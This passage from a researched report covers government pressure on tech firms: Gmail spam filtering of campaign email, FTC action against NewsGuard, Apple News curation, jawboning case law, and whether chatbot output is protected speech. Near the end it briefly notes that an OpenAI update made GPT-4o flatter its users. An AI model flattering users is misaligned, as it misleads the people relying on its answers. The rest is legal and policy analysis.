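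This theory avoided the problem that had defeated the RNC, because the injured party was now the email's recipient. But Ferguson did not identify any statement by Google that had misled anyone. Google could also argue that users can avoid the harm by moving messages out of the spam folder. Doing so had worked very well on Gmail in the North Carolina State experiment, although people seldom look in that folder. As evidence of motive, Ferguson cited a 2018 news story about a leaked video in which company executives were upset by Donald Trump's election, which is little evidence of how a filter worked seven years later.

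Spam experts blamed WinRed's own sending habits. WinRed had almost four times as many spamtrap hits as ActBlue in the last week of July 2025, Krebs on Security reported. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the SURBL blocklist, said the problem was the lists that senders used and insisted the political content was irrelevant. When WinRed asked why SURBL had flagged it, Dijkxhoorn offered likely causes, but he said WinRed's only reply was "You are interfering with U.S. elections".

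Some conservatives had made a similar diagnosis years earlier. The commentator Erickson, who was getting a lot of email from Republican candidates he had never signed up for, blamed consultants who abused and shared their lists. WinRed disputes that its sending habits were the problem and says that outside blocklists had labeled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". If that is right, content affected at least some of the listings. But WinRed has a stake in the dispute, as does SURBL, which was defending its own product.

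Both accounts could be partly true because Gmail had been relying on an outside blocklist. Google could have applied the list to everyone without partisan intent, even if the list was wrong about WinRed. Google stopped using it on September 15, 2025, 11 weeks after Targeted Victory's first warning but only 18 days after Ferguson's letter. The Daily Wire reported that, according to a spokesperson, Gmail would use its own protections instead, and WinRed says Google made that commitment in a letter to Ferguson. The timing suggests that Google responded to a regulator's threat after weeks of messages to customer support had failed, although press coverage may also have contributed.

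Money was at stake whichever account is right. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a study by the economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who found that first-time donations through WinRed fell 75 percent below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between June 30 and September 15. Earlier, from February to April, filtering on Outlook alone coincided with an 83 percent drop. In total, they estimated that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is about $820 each, a lot for a first online gift, so the estimate presumably includes what new donors would have given later.

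A plot inside Google fits the pattern poorly. Three competing companies are unlikely to have turned against WinRed together, while a shared blocklist or a change in how WinRed's customers sent email could affect all three at once. A low donation count cannot show whether the filters were wrong, because blocking unwanted email also prevents some donations. The Bull Moose Project's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* makes the better conservative argument, that the experts' explanation leaves a few companies with great power over political communication and nobody to hold them to account, which would be a problem even if every filtering decision were honest.

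Ferguson's letter does not appear to have led to an FTC case over Gmail, though some conservatives wanted one. A columnist in The Washington Times (2025) complained that Google had fixed only what it got caught doing.

### A permanent program

On August 17, 2026, seven months after it won in the appeals court, Google announced a Gmail Verified Sender Program for political committees. The program began on September 8, in time for the midterm elections, and Google did not present it as a temporary test. It is open to far more senders than the pilot was, including state and local campaigns and political action committees of all kinds. A nonprofit called Campaign Verify checks each committee's identity. Members must keep spam reports within Google's usual limit of 0.3 percent, averaged over 14 days.

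Google has not promised that the program bypasses the spam filter, although news reports described it that way. Its help page says that the program helps committees "reliably deliver" messages that follow the rules. NGP VAN, which sells campaign software to Democrats, told its customers that the program neither bypasses the filter nor guarantees a place in the inbox (Cocito, 2026, *Gmail Verified Sender Program*). But CaptainDNS noticed that suspended committees return to "standard spam filtering", which implies that members in good standing get different treatment. Google has not explained what that treatment is. It had to describe the 2022 pilot in detail for the FEC's review, but the 2026 help page is much vaguer.

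Republicans got a pilot that resembled their bill, the end of a blocklist that had hurt their fundraising platform, and a lasting program for campaigns, although their legal efforts won them no finding of bias, no damages and no access to Google's records. The evidence that pressure produced these changes is strongest for the pilot, because Google told the FEC that it wanted to address complaints about its filter. The evidence is weaker for the 2026 program. Google's spokesperson said the company wanted long-term clarity for campaigns and users, while Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, believed it was placating Republicans who had a false grievance. No court or agency had ordered Google to do anything, so it presumably saw some advantage in the program, plausibly an end to four years of accusations.

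Democrats may benefit as well, as some of them hoped, since they have generally been better at raising money online. Other Democrats feared that the program would help so-called scam PACs, which spend little of what they raise on campaigns. Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, told the New York Times that the program could be a "put-up or shut-up moment" for people who blamed bias for their spam problems. It could be one if Google publishes how many committees from each party qualify, how many it suspends and where their email ends up.

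## Publishers who contest how their news is rated and ranked

When a platform ranks a publisher's stories lower, fewer people read them and see the ads beside them. A poor reliability score can cut the publisher's income even if its audience stays the same. Software places most online advertising, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). No advertiser can inspect that many sites, so agencies use lists of sites to include or avoid, some of which rely on ratings from outside companies.

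Suppose a news site scores 62 out of 100 and earns $1 million a year from ads, 30 percent of it through an agency that requires a score of at least 60. If the rater takes off five points for handling corrections poorly, the site drops to 57 and loses $300,000 a year. If every agency used the same cutoff, it would lose all $1 million. A publisher can therefore object to the score or to the number of ad buyers who use it.

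### Facebook's adjustments from 2017 to 2020

Facebook faced complaints from conservative publishers years before the current disputes. In late 2017 it was preparing to show users less political news. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2020, citing people familiar with the matter, that Facebook's policy executives feared the change would hit right-leaning outlets such as The Daily Wire hardest. Engineers then redesigned it so that left-leaning sites such as Mother Jones lost more than originally planned, and Mark Zuckerberg approved the result. Facebook replied that it had made no changes "with the intent of impacting individual publishers", which does not rule out shifting the ranking from one political side to the other.

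The other episode concerned Facebook's penalties for misinformation. Outside fact-checkers rated posts, and a page with repeated false ratings, known as strikes, could lose reach and the right to advertise. In August 2020 NBC News reported on leaked internal records showing that employees had deleted strikes against some conservative pages. Facebook said that fact-checkers decide how to rate a post, while the company decides whether repeated ratings deserve further penalties. This explains who had the authority to remove the strikes but not why these pages benefited. The records are closer to evidence of unequal treatment than anything in the Gmail study, since they concern exceptions to a written rule. But an investigator would still have to compare how Facebook handled similar appeals from left-leaning pages.

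### How NewsGuard scores a news site

The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded NewsGuard in 2018. The company has rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites. Its analysts score each site out of 100 using nine criteria, each worth a set number of points. The criteria include whether a site repeatedly publishes provably false information, uses several sources and differing viewpoints, corrects its errors, and discloses who owns and finances it.

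NewsGuard subscribers see an icon with a site's score next to links in their search results and social media feeds. They can also open a "Nutrition Label" that gives the site's result on each criterion, with evidence. Publishers can respond before a rating appears, and NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its staff. This process is much more open to publishers than Gmail's filter is to campaigns. Anyone can check whether a site names its owner, but some criteria leave a lot to the analyst, who has to decide how many false stories count as "repeatedly" and which opposing views a fair article should include.

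Newsmax, a conservative cable network and website with a low score, has accused NewsGuard of bias against conservative media since 2022. NewsGuard answers that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and that the conservative Daily Caller scores higher than the liberal Daily Kos. It thinks Newsmax is unhappy about scoring below the conservative outlets it competes with for advertisers. These comparisons are weak evidence of fairness because NewsGuard chose them. A low average score for conservative sites wouldn't prove bias either, because applying the same rule to every site could produce one. A better test would be to have analysts with different politics score the same articles with the outlets' names removed, at least for the criteria that depend on the articles.

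Complaints also come from the left. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with low ratings, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion.

The publishers' best argument, which doesn't require proof of bias, is that a poor rating can cost them revenue and they have no outside body to appeal to. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, said in December 2024 that a poor NewsGuard rating "can choke off the advertising dollars" on which many websites depend, according to The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard*. If the rating is an opinion, a publisher that sues will probably lose, however much money the rating costs it.

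The raters reply that a score is an opinion published with its reasons, and that advertisers can ignore it. This is a strong answer for a single small company, and NewsGuard says it has less than 0.1 percent of the market for brand-safety tools, which advertisers use to keep their ads away from embarrassing content. The FTC built its case on the possibility of the largest agencies agreeing to follow one standard. That would make the raters' answer much weaker, because a publisher with a poor rating could no longer look for a buyer who judged it differently.

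### The FTC demands NewsGuard's files

In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, told four technology companies that NewsGuard belonged to a "censorship cartel". The same month Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" that might violate antitrust law. Two months later Donald Trump chose both men to chair their agencies.

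On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered nearly every document the company had created or received since 2018, including reporters' notes, financial reports and the names of its customers. NewsGuard turned over more than 40,000 pages. It says its legal costs were nearly 30 percent of the revenue from its services for advertisers.

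NewsGuard argues that the purpose of the investigation was to impose this expense. It cites an April 2025 interview in which Ferguson said that regulators can audit and investigate a company at great cost to it, so "the path of least resistance is: 'Do what we say'". The FTC maintains that NewsGuard mischaracterized Ferguson's remarks and cannot show that the antitrust investigation was retaliation (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

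### How a merger order reached advertisers

The FTC found a more effective way to limit the use of ratings when the advertising group Omnicom wanted to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The deal, which would create the world's largest buyer of advertising space, needed the FTC's approval.

In June 2025 the FTC proposed to approve the merger if Omnicom agreed not to direct clients' spending according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax objected that this condition would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard, whose criteria are journalistic. Newsmax sent the FTC a 14-page letter that mentioned NewsGuard more than a dozen times, ran stories, and posted messages to Ferguson on X.

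The final order, issued on September 26, closed the gap. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the forbidden grounds for steering ads include publishers' commitment to diversity programs, adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party, and views on "the veracity of news reporting", such as calling something misinformation. The FTC (2025) attributed the changes to public comments. According to NewsGuard, the only comments asking for such a restriction came from Newsmax and groups it funds. If so, this is an unusually clear case of a low-rated publisher getting a regulator to change the rules for the rater's customers.

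NewsGuard calls the result a blacklist, which overstates it. The order does not mention NewsGuard by name, applies only to ad buying in the United States, and makes an exception for a client's own instructions:

| What Omnicom might do | Under the final order |
|---|---|
| Use reliability ratings to decide where all clients' ads go | Forbidden |
| Build a list from such ratings because a client expressly asked for one | Allowed |
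| Offer that client's list to another client | Forbidden |
| Avoid sites with fraudulent content | Allowed |

NewsGuard also wrongly claims in its complaint that the FTC removed the original language about political viewpoints. The final order keeps that language and adds to it, as MediaPost noted in *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*.

The order can still hurt NewsGuard, even with the exception for clients. An agency could previously apply ratings for thousands of clients at once, but now each client has to ask, and many probably won't. Those that do may worry about drawing attention, because Omnicom must report to the FTC how often each publisher appears on clients' exclusion lists for reasons of political ideology. A monitor paid by Omnicom checks compliance for up to five years, and the order lasts for ten.

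Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft order, concludes in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the order's main purpose was to frighten agencies and that advertisers may lose the most. There is some evidence that businesses have become cautious. One longtime NewsGuard client that did significant business with the merging companies said it would not renew its contract, citing "recent developments".

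In April 2026 the FTC and eight states extended similar limits to three more agency groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The FTC alleged in its complaint that the big agencies had used trade associations since 2018 to set a common "Brand Safety Floor". Sites that fell below it, including those accused of misinformation, could become ineligible for any ads. The FTC argued that this kept agencies from competing on safety standards and left advertisers without standards suited to their needs.

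The publishers' argument is strongest here, because an agreement among buyers can harm a publisher in ways one buyer's opinion can't. But the three agencies settled, and a federal court in Texas approved the terms without a trial on whether they had colluded. Omnicom and Interpublic had also settled without admitting a violation. NewsGuard's role in the alleged scheme is especially doubtful. Crovitz said the company doesn't work with the three agencies, according to MediaPost's *FTC* coverage of the settlement.

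The remedy also goes further than ending an agreement, because the FTC's order bars Omnicom from using an outside rater's journalistic standards as its default even if it chooses them on its own. If the problem was that rivals had adopted the same standard, the FTC could have forbidden them to coordinate and left each free to choose its own ratings.

### NewsGuard v. FTC

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on February 6, 2026, in federal court in Washington, D.C. It argued that they had retaliated against it for protected speech and that the demand for its files was unconstitutionally broad. It asked the court to block both the demand and the merger condition.

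The FTC refused in March to cancel the demand, then withdrew it on April 16. The agency told the court that its settlement with the three agencies had resolved the issues behind the demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard replied that the settlement left it worse off because more of its potential customers now faced restrictions.

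Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied a preliminary injunction, which would have protected NewsGuard while the case continued. According to one of NewsGuard's lawyers, Friedrich found that the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo. The denial, the latest ruling, did not decide whether the FTC had coerced anyone or violated the Constitution. NewsGuard was free to ask again but appealed instead. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that the appeals court judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer at the October 6, 2026 hearing about what harm the FTC had caused.

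Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on ads appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, did better against the FTC than NewsGuard. It received a similar demand on the same day, but in August 2025 a judge blocked the demand and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". An appeals court refused to lift the block in October. One important difference is that the FTC was still pursuing Media Matters' documents, whereas it had dropped its demand to NewsGuard before Friedrich ruled. NewsGuard's remaining dispute was mostly about orders that other companies had accepted. Omnicom wanted its merger and had little reason to risk it to defend a small supplier.

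### The stories Apple News features

Five days after NewsGuard sued, Ferguson wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about Apple News, which comes with many Apple devices. The letter followed studies by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog. One found that none of the app's 620 top stories in January 2026 came from conservative outlets, according to AP (2026). MRC Free Speech America (2026), the center's own publication, noted that Trump had shared a news report about the group's research before Ferguson acted.

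The count depends on which outlets the center labels conservative, but chance is unlikely to explain it. If conservative outlets had supplied just 1 percent of the available stories and Apple had picked at random, a run of 620 without a single one would happen about once in 500 tries. Apple must have selected stories in a way that left these outlets out. Its editors might have avoided them for their politics, favored a short list of large publishers, or applied a standard of reliability. The count doesn't show which, but an auditor could find out by checking which stories the editors considered and how they treated similar reporting from each side.

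Ferguson acknowledged that the FTC cannot require Apple to curate news by ideology, Reuters reported. His letter, like the Gmail letter, relied on consumer protection law, under which Apple could be liable if its choices contradicted its terms of service or what users reasonably expected. He still urged Cook to review the feed and take corrective action. Apple could address the deception concern by disclosing how it chooses stories, without changing which ones it chooses, but the Media Research Center wanted more conservative stories in the feed.

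### Ratings inside chatbots

NewsGuard offers AI developers its ratings of news publishers for training models and for choosing sources when a chatbot searches the web. It also sells descriptions of known false claims, which developers can use to filter a model's output. A chatbot's answers could therefore exclude a low-rated publisher, just as an advertising campaign can.

NewsGuard's *Microsoft's Copilot* (2024) describes a partnership that let Microsoft's chatbot draw on both NewsGuard's reliability scores and its data on false claims. Copilot was the first AI product to get them. NewsGuard says the data made Copilot more accurate on the news, but it was promoting its own product, and the case study includes no test of how the scores changed which outlets Copilot cited.

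Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, also questioned Microsoft in December 2024 about its support for a NewsGuard program that teaches students to judge news sources. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Investigation Leads Microsoft to Disavow Support*, Microsoft answered that its support had been limited to a donation in 2018 and asked NewsGuard to stop crediting it. That answer can only have been about the school program, given Microsoft's Copilot partnership with NewsGuard.

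In late 2025 Microsoft removed references to NewsGuard from the web page for Search Coach, a research tool for students. A spokesman told The Daily Wire, which NewsGuard rates as unreliable, that Microsoft regularly reviews its partnerships and "did not renew our contract with NewsGuard". The spokesman didn't mention Copilot or give politics as the reason. Copilot probably lost NewsGuard's data as well, and a year of complaints may have made the contract less attractive, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed either. The advertising orders don't apply to AI developers, so they played no direct part.

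A rating can still appear in a chatbot's answers after a contract ends. The Daily Wire found that Grok, the chatbot on X, cites NewsGuard when a user asks whether the outlet can be trusted. The citation tells the user whose opinion it is. If a developer instead uses scores to choose sources before the chatbot answers, the reader and the publisher may not know that an outlet was excluded because of its rating.

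## When government pressure becomes unlawful coercion

Requests like the one Ferguson sent to Apple are hard to classify under American law. The First Amendment restrains the government, but an official who writes a letter has not banned anything, and the company that receives it decides whether to comply. Since 1963 the courts have tried to define when the government is responsible for that decision.

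### The Rhode Island booksellers

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to combat juvenile delinquency. The commission sent booksellers notices listing a total of 106 books and magazines that its members thought unsuitable for minors, and thanked the booksellers for cooperating in removing them. It also told them that the police had the same list and that the attorney general would act against anyone who did not comply. A few days later, police officers visited some shops to ask what the booksellers had done. The commission could not prosecute anyone, and no court had found the books obscene, but the booksellers almost always removed them.

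Rhode Island's highest court saw no censorship in this, since a bookseller could ignore the notices and defend the books at trial. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). It looked at what the commission was trying to do and how booksellers understood the notices, and observed that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The justices objected to a system that removed books without a trial at which someone could have defended them, and they didn't ask whether any of the books were obscene. Officials could still give honest advice about what the law required.

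The law professor Genevieve Lakier explains why the booksellers gave in so easily. A shop sells many titles and loses little by dropping one, but keeping it may bring a prosecution and bad publicity. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), Lakier contrasts the booksellers with the steel companies that President Kennedy pressed to hold down prices in 1962. The steel companies raised prices again within a year because obeying was expensive. A chatbot developer is in a similar position to the booksellers. It earns almost nothing from any one answer about a senator, while the government may control its mergers, contracts and taxes.

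For the next six decades the Supreme Court left the subject alone, and lower courts reached conflicting results. Lakier and Volokh (2025), a law professor who testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in October 2025, describe these cases among others:

| What the official did | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| A New York City welfare official urged stores not to sell a board game that mocked people on welfare | Lawful, because it was a sincere request without a threat (1983) |
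| A borough council asked a bank to remove billboards from its land and mentioned possible legal procedures | Lawful, because the council used much less force than Rhode Island had (1984) |
| A federal commission told 7-Eleven and other retailers that it might name them as distributors of pornography | Lawful, because the commission could not prosecute anyone (1991) |
| Staten Island's borough president objected to an antigay billboard and reminded its owner how much it earned there | Possibly coercion, because a jury could find an implied threat (2003) |
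| A Chicago-area sheriff told Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a site that carried sex ads | Coercion, even though the sheriff could not have prosecuted them (2015) |

In these cases, some judges asked what the official intended and how the recipient understood the official. Others also required a threat strong enough that the recipient could not reasonably have refused. The amount of pressure does not explain the results. The bank agreed to remove the billboards, and many of the retailers stopped selling *Playboy* and *Penthouse*.

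### What *Vullo* decided

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In 2018, after a mass shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, she published letters urging these companies to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA and similar groups. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped selling NRA-branded policies. Three insurers gave up the policies, and the NRA said that several banks withdrew bids for its business.

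All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Vullo was free to criticize the NRA and pursue real violations of insurance law, as Deseret News (2024) reported. But Vullo could not use those powers to punish the group's advocacy, even though some of the policies were illegal and she had offered leniency instead of threatening a penalty.

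The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at the official's conduct in context, could understand it as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts weigh four factors, none of which settles the matter alone:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
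- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

Lakier reads *Vullo* as a broad rule against every threat or inducement that officials use to suppress speech, even mild or unsuccessful ones. Derek Bambauer, another law professor, thought the Court had decided the case on procedural grounds. Lakier's reading fits the Court's reasoning better, since the justices rejected several excuses that lower courts had accepted. But Bambauer has a point that the case settled little. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) noted that the Court assumed the NRA's account was true and that the NRA still had to prove it.

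The NRA never got the chance because a federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025. The court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that what they did was illegal.

### One letter in three versions

Suppose the chatbot still ranks Senator Marsh last for honesty, and a state attorney general friendly with Marsh writes to the developer. The attorney general enforces the state's consumer protection law and is already investigating how the developer bills its subscribers.

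> **Version 1.** Your chatbot ranks Senator Marsh last of four senators for honesty. I think this is unfair, and I enclose the ethics board's decision, which the chatbot misdescribes. I hope you will reconsider. The choice is yours, and it will not affect anything my office does.

> **Version 2.** Your chatbot's ranking of Senator Marsh is an insult to the people of this state, where you have many paying customers. As attorney general, I enforce the laws that protect them. Please tell my deputy by Friday what you have done about the ranking.

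> **Version 3.** Remove the ranking of Senator Marsh by Friday. If you do, I will close the investigation into your billing. If you do not, I will expand it.

The first version is lawful persuasion, even if it works. The attorney general gives a reason, encloses the evidence and promises not to retaliate. That promise matters because the attorney general controls the power that the developer would fear. Volokh gave little weight to a similar promise from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which told social media companies that it would not act against them if they ignored its warnings about false information. CISA had no regulatory power over the companies, and it had promised nothing on behalf of the agencies that did.

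Version 2 is unlawful coercion, although it mentions no penalty. The attorney general reminds the developer of its income in the state and of the power to enforce the law, then sets a deadline for an answer. The insult alone would be lawful, because officials may be rude. The Staten Island letter had a similar reminder about money and also directed the company to an aide. In the Backpage case, the judges thought the most revealing line in the sheriff's letter was a request for the name of a contact at the company. A court that followed *Vullo* would probably let a suit over this version go ahead, though one that followed the 1991 ruling on pornography might have dismissed it. The suit would be stronger if internal emails showed that the developer's lawyers feared an investigation.

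Version 3 is coercion on any reading of *Vullo*. It would still be coercion if the developer really had overcharged its customers, or if it refused to change the answer.

The developer would have a weaker case if Marsh signed the second version as a senator, without the line about enforcement. In 2023 an appeals court held that Amazon could not reasonably have felt coerced by a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren about a book on COVID-19, because one senator has no power to punish a company. Lakier thinks courts should look at what the particular legislator can do. A committee chair, for example, can call a hearing that a company dreads or advance a bill that would cut its profits.

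The attorney general might instead threaten to denounce the developer at a press conference. Judges have been reluctant to treat bad publicity as coercion, because officials need to be able to criticize companies. Lakier argues that officials may hold the press conference but may not offer to cancel it in return for obedience. This distinction is sensible because others can judge whether a public accusation is fair, which they can't do if a private threat works and the accusation is never made.

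The law is least developed when an official wants more speech. The attorney general could demand that the chatbot praise Marsh's record on ethics, much as Gmail's critics wanted more campaign email delivered and Apple's wanted more conservative stories featured. Lakier found no court decision on whether such informal pressure violates the First Amendment. Lakier argues that it does, because the amendment also protects a refusal to speak, but expects that only the company under pressure could sue.

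By these standards, Ferguson's letter to Apple is a close case. Ferguson led an agency with power over Apple and asked for a change the agency could not order. A court would have to decide whether the references to consumer protection law were honest advice about legal risk or a veiled threat.

### *Murthy* and the problem of proof

The largest dispute over jawboning began when Missouri, Louisiana and several individual users accused the Biden administration of pressing social media platforms to remove or demote posts about vaccine side effects, pandemic lockdowns, the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, election fraud and Hunter Biden's laptop.

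In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that White House officials had probably coerced the platforms. The officials had asked them to remove some content "ASAP". When platforms hesitated, officials said that they were considering their options and that people at the highest levels of the White House shared their concerns. They also raised the prospect of new laws and enforcement.

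The Fifth Circuit went further with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It found no threats but held that the agency had broken the law by encouraging the platforms so heavily that their decisions became the government's. CDC officials had advised the platforms on what counted as misinformation, and the platforms had rewritten their rules to match. Volokh sees some merit in this approach when the cooperation is systematic. The police can't avoid the rules on searches by asking a private person to do the searching, and perhaps officials likewise should not be able to run a standing program for removing speech through private companies. The objection is that the approach would also prohibit useful contacts. Under it, the FBI would violate the First Amendment if it told a platform that an account was a front for the terrorist group ISIS and the platform agreed to close the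 account. *Vullo* kept coercion as the test, which makes the Fifth Circuit's broader theory harder to defend.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the government had acted unlawfully. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the users needed evidence linking government pressure to the removal of their own posts. The platforms had their own rules against misinformation and had often refused officials' requests. The majority also doubted some of the lower courts' findings of fact.

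This requirement is hard to meet. Suppose a platform would have removed 60 of 100 posts about vaccines under its own rules, but removed 80 after officials complained. The pressure caused 20 removals, but none of the 80 users whose posts were removed can tell whether theirs was among them. Each has a one-in-four chance. The Fifth Circuit had accepted evidence that pressure made removals more likely, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach. It also refused to issue an order about future conduct without evidence that the pressure was continuing.

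The case ended in a settlement, which the Justice Department (2026) announced in March 2026 along with an agreement in a related case. For ten years, the Surgeon General's office, the CDC and CISA may not threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube to make them suppress protected speech. The order covers only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official ones, according to Particle News, and the agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong. The government did not admit wrongdoing.

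Both sides could claim a victory while giving up little. The Trump administration accepted limits on three agencies because of what its predecessor had done, and the order doesn't bind the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), or mention chatbots. Missouri, which had sued over pressure on social media, was by then pressing chatbot makers itself over their answers about Trump.

### Both parties accuse the other

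Republicans have extended the complaint to AI. In a December 2024 report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. They objected to the administration's pressure on developers to reduce bias and promote equity, and to federal grants for software that detects misinformation. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, later asked 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, for their communications with the administration about moderating content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

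The staff were right that the administration wanted to influence how AI systems behave. But under *Vullo*, a general call for fairness or a research grant isn't coercion unless an official attaches a threat or a reward to a demand about speech. The voluntary commitments that leading developers made at the White House in 2023, which included research on bias and discrimination, deserve a closer look because the administration was preparing AI regulation at the time. Still, the developers had their own reasons to sign, and proof of coercion would have to come from private messages of the kind Jordan requested. His letters also applied some pressure, because he was a committee chairman with subpoena power.

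Critics make the same charge against the Trump administration. Lakier writes that no earlier administration has used financial and regulatory threats so aggressively to make private institutions suppress speech, and gives universities, law firms and television networks as examples. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, called for broadcasters to act over remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel and told them, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Volokh, one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, told the Republican-led Senate committee that Carr's statements may have violated the First Amendment.

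### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

The rule against informal threats stops officials from doing indirectly what they may not do directly. If the First Amendment did not protect chatbot answers at all, a state could order a developer to change them, and a developer that received a threatening letter would have a much weaker legal claim.

The closest Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts under its own rules, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. A state may not override those choices to create what it considers a better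 balance of views. Justice Samuel Alito dismissed this part of the opinion as nonbinding, but it gives Apple a strong defense for the way it selects news.

*Moody* helps chatbot developers less. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Barrett, writing separately, asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

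A trial judge considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk with invented characters. Garcia sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company had compared chatbots to video games and other protected media without explaining why a language model's words should count as speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

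In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued for protecting what a chatbot produces because its developer may have rights in that output, and users certainly have a right to read the answers and to use the software for their own writing. They did not argue that the chatbot itself has rights. The argument from users is stronger, because a voter who wants to know about Marsh's ethics fine loses the same information whether a state suppresses a pamphlet about the fine or a chatbot's summary of it.

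In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues that the Constitution does not protect what a model writes as speech. A developer builds a model that can produce almost any sentence, so a particular sentence does not communicate the developer's ideas, and the model has no constitutionally protected ideas of its own. Salib also worries that if every answer counted as protected speech, courts might strike down laws that stop chatbots from giving instructions for making weapons. But courts already allow some limits on speech that helps people commit crimes.

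Salib's main argument gives a developer its strongest claim when an official attacks its written rules and a weaker one when the official complains about a stray sentence, though readers have an interest in both cases. A developer that writes a rule against ranking politicians by character, then trains its model to follow the rule, has made an editorial choice much like those in *Moody*. But no person chose the words the chatbot used to describe Marsh's vote on the police files. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter its users also shows that a model can behave in ways its developer never wanted.

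### Why few cases reach a judgment

The company that receives a threat is in the best position to sue, because it has the letter and, under *Vullo*, doesn't need to show that the threat worked. But it usually has more to lose from a fight with its regulator than from changing one answer. Lakier points out that the insurers did not sue Vullo, and the credit card companies did not sue the sheriff. In the 1970s the FCC's chairman pressed the television networks to keep sex and violence out of early evening programs. The writers sued, while network executives testified that the decision had been their own. Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon is a rare exception.

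People who lose speech or information have more reason to sue but rarely know what happened. The NRA learned some of what it alleged about Vullo from a confidential source. A chatbot's users are worse off than the social media users in *Murthy*, who at least knew that their posts had disappeared. If a developer adds a line about senators to an unpublished part of its system prompt, users see only the chatbot's answers, which vary anyway. To sue, a user would have to discover the official's message, show that it caused the change and persuade a judge that the output was speech.

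A plaintiff who overcomes all this may still get very little. Federal law lets people seek damages from state officials who violate their First Amendment rights, but qualified immunity often defeats these claims, as it did the NRA's. Congress has never created the same right against federal officials, though Lakier wants it to. Courts can order federal officials to stop, but only if the pressure is likely to continue. So if a federal official made one threatening call, got the answer changed and never called again, the people affected would probably have no remedy.

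## Investigations and consumer-protection threats over chatbot answers

American officials who cannot order a company to change a chatbot's political answers may still be able to investigate it for false advertising. If the company promised neutral facts, officials can treat an answer they dislike as a defective product and its readers as cheated customers. Missouri's attorney general tried this in 2025, and a year later the FTC proposed a similar approach nationwide.

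### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

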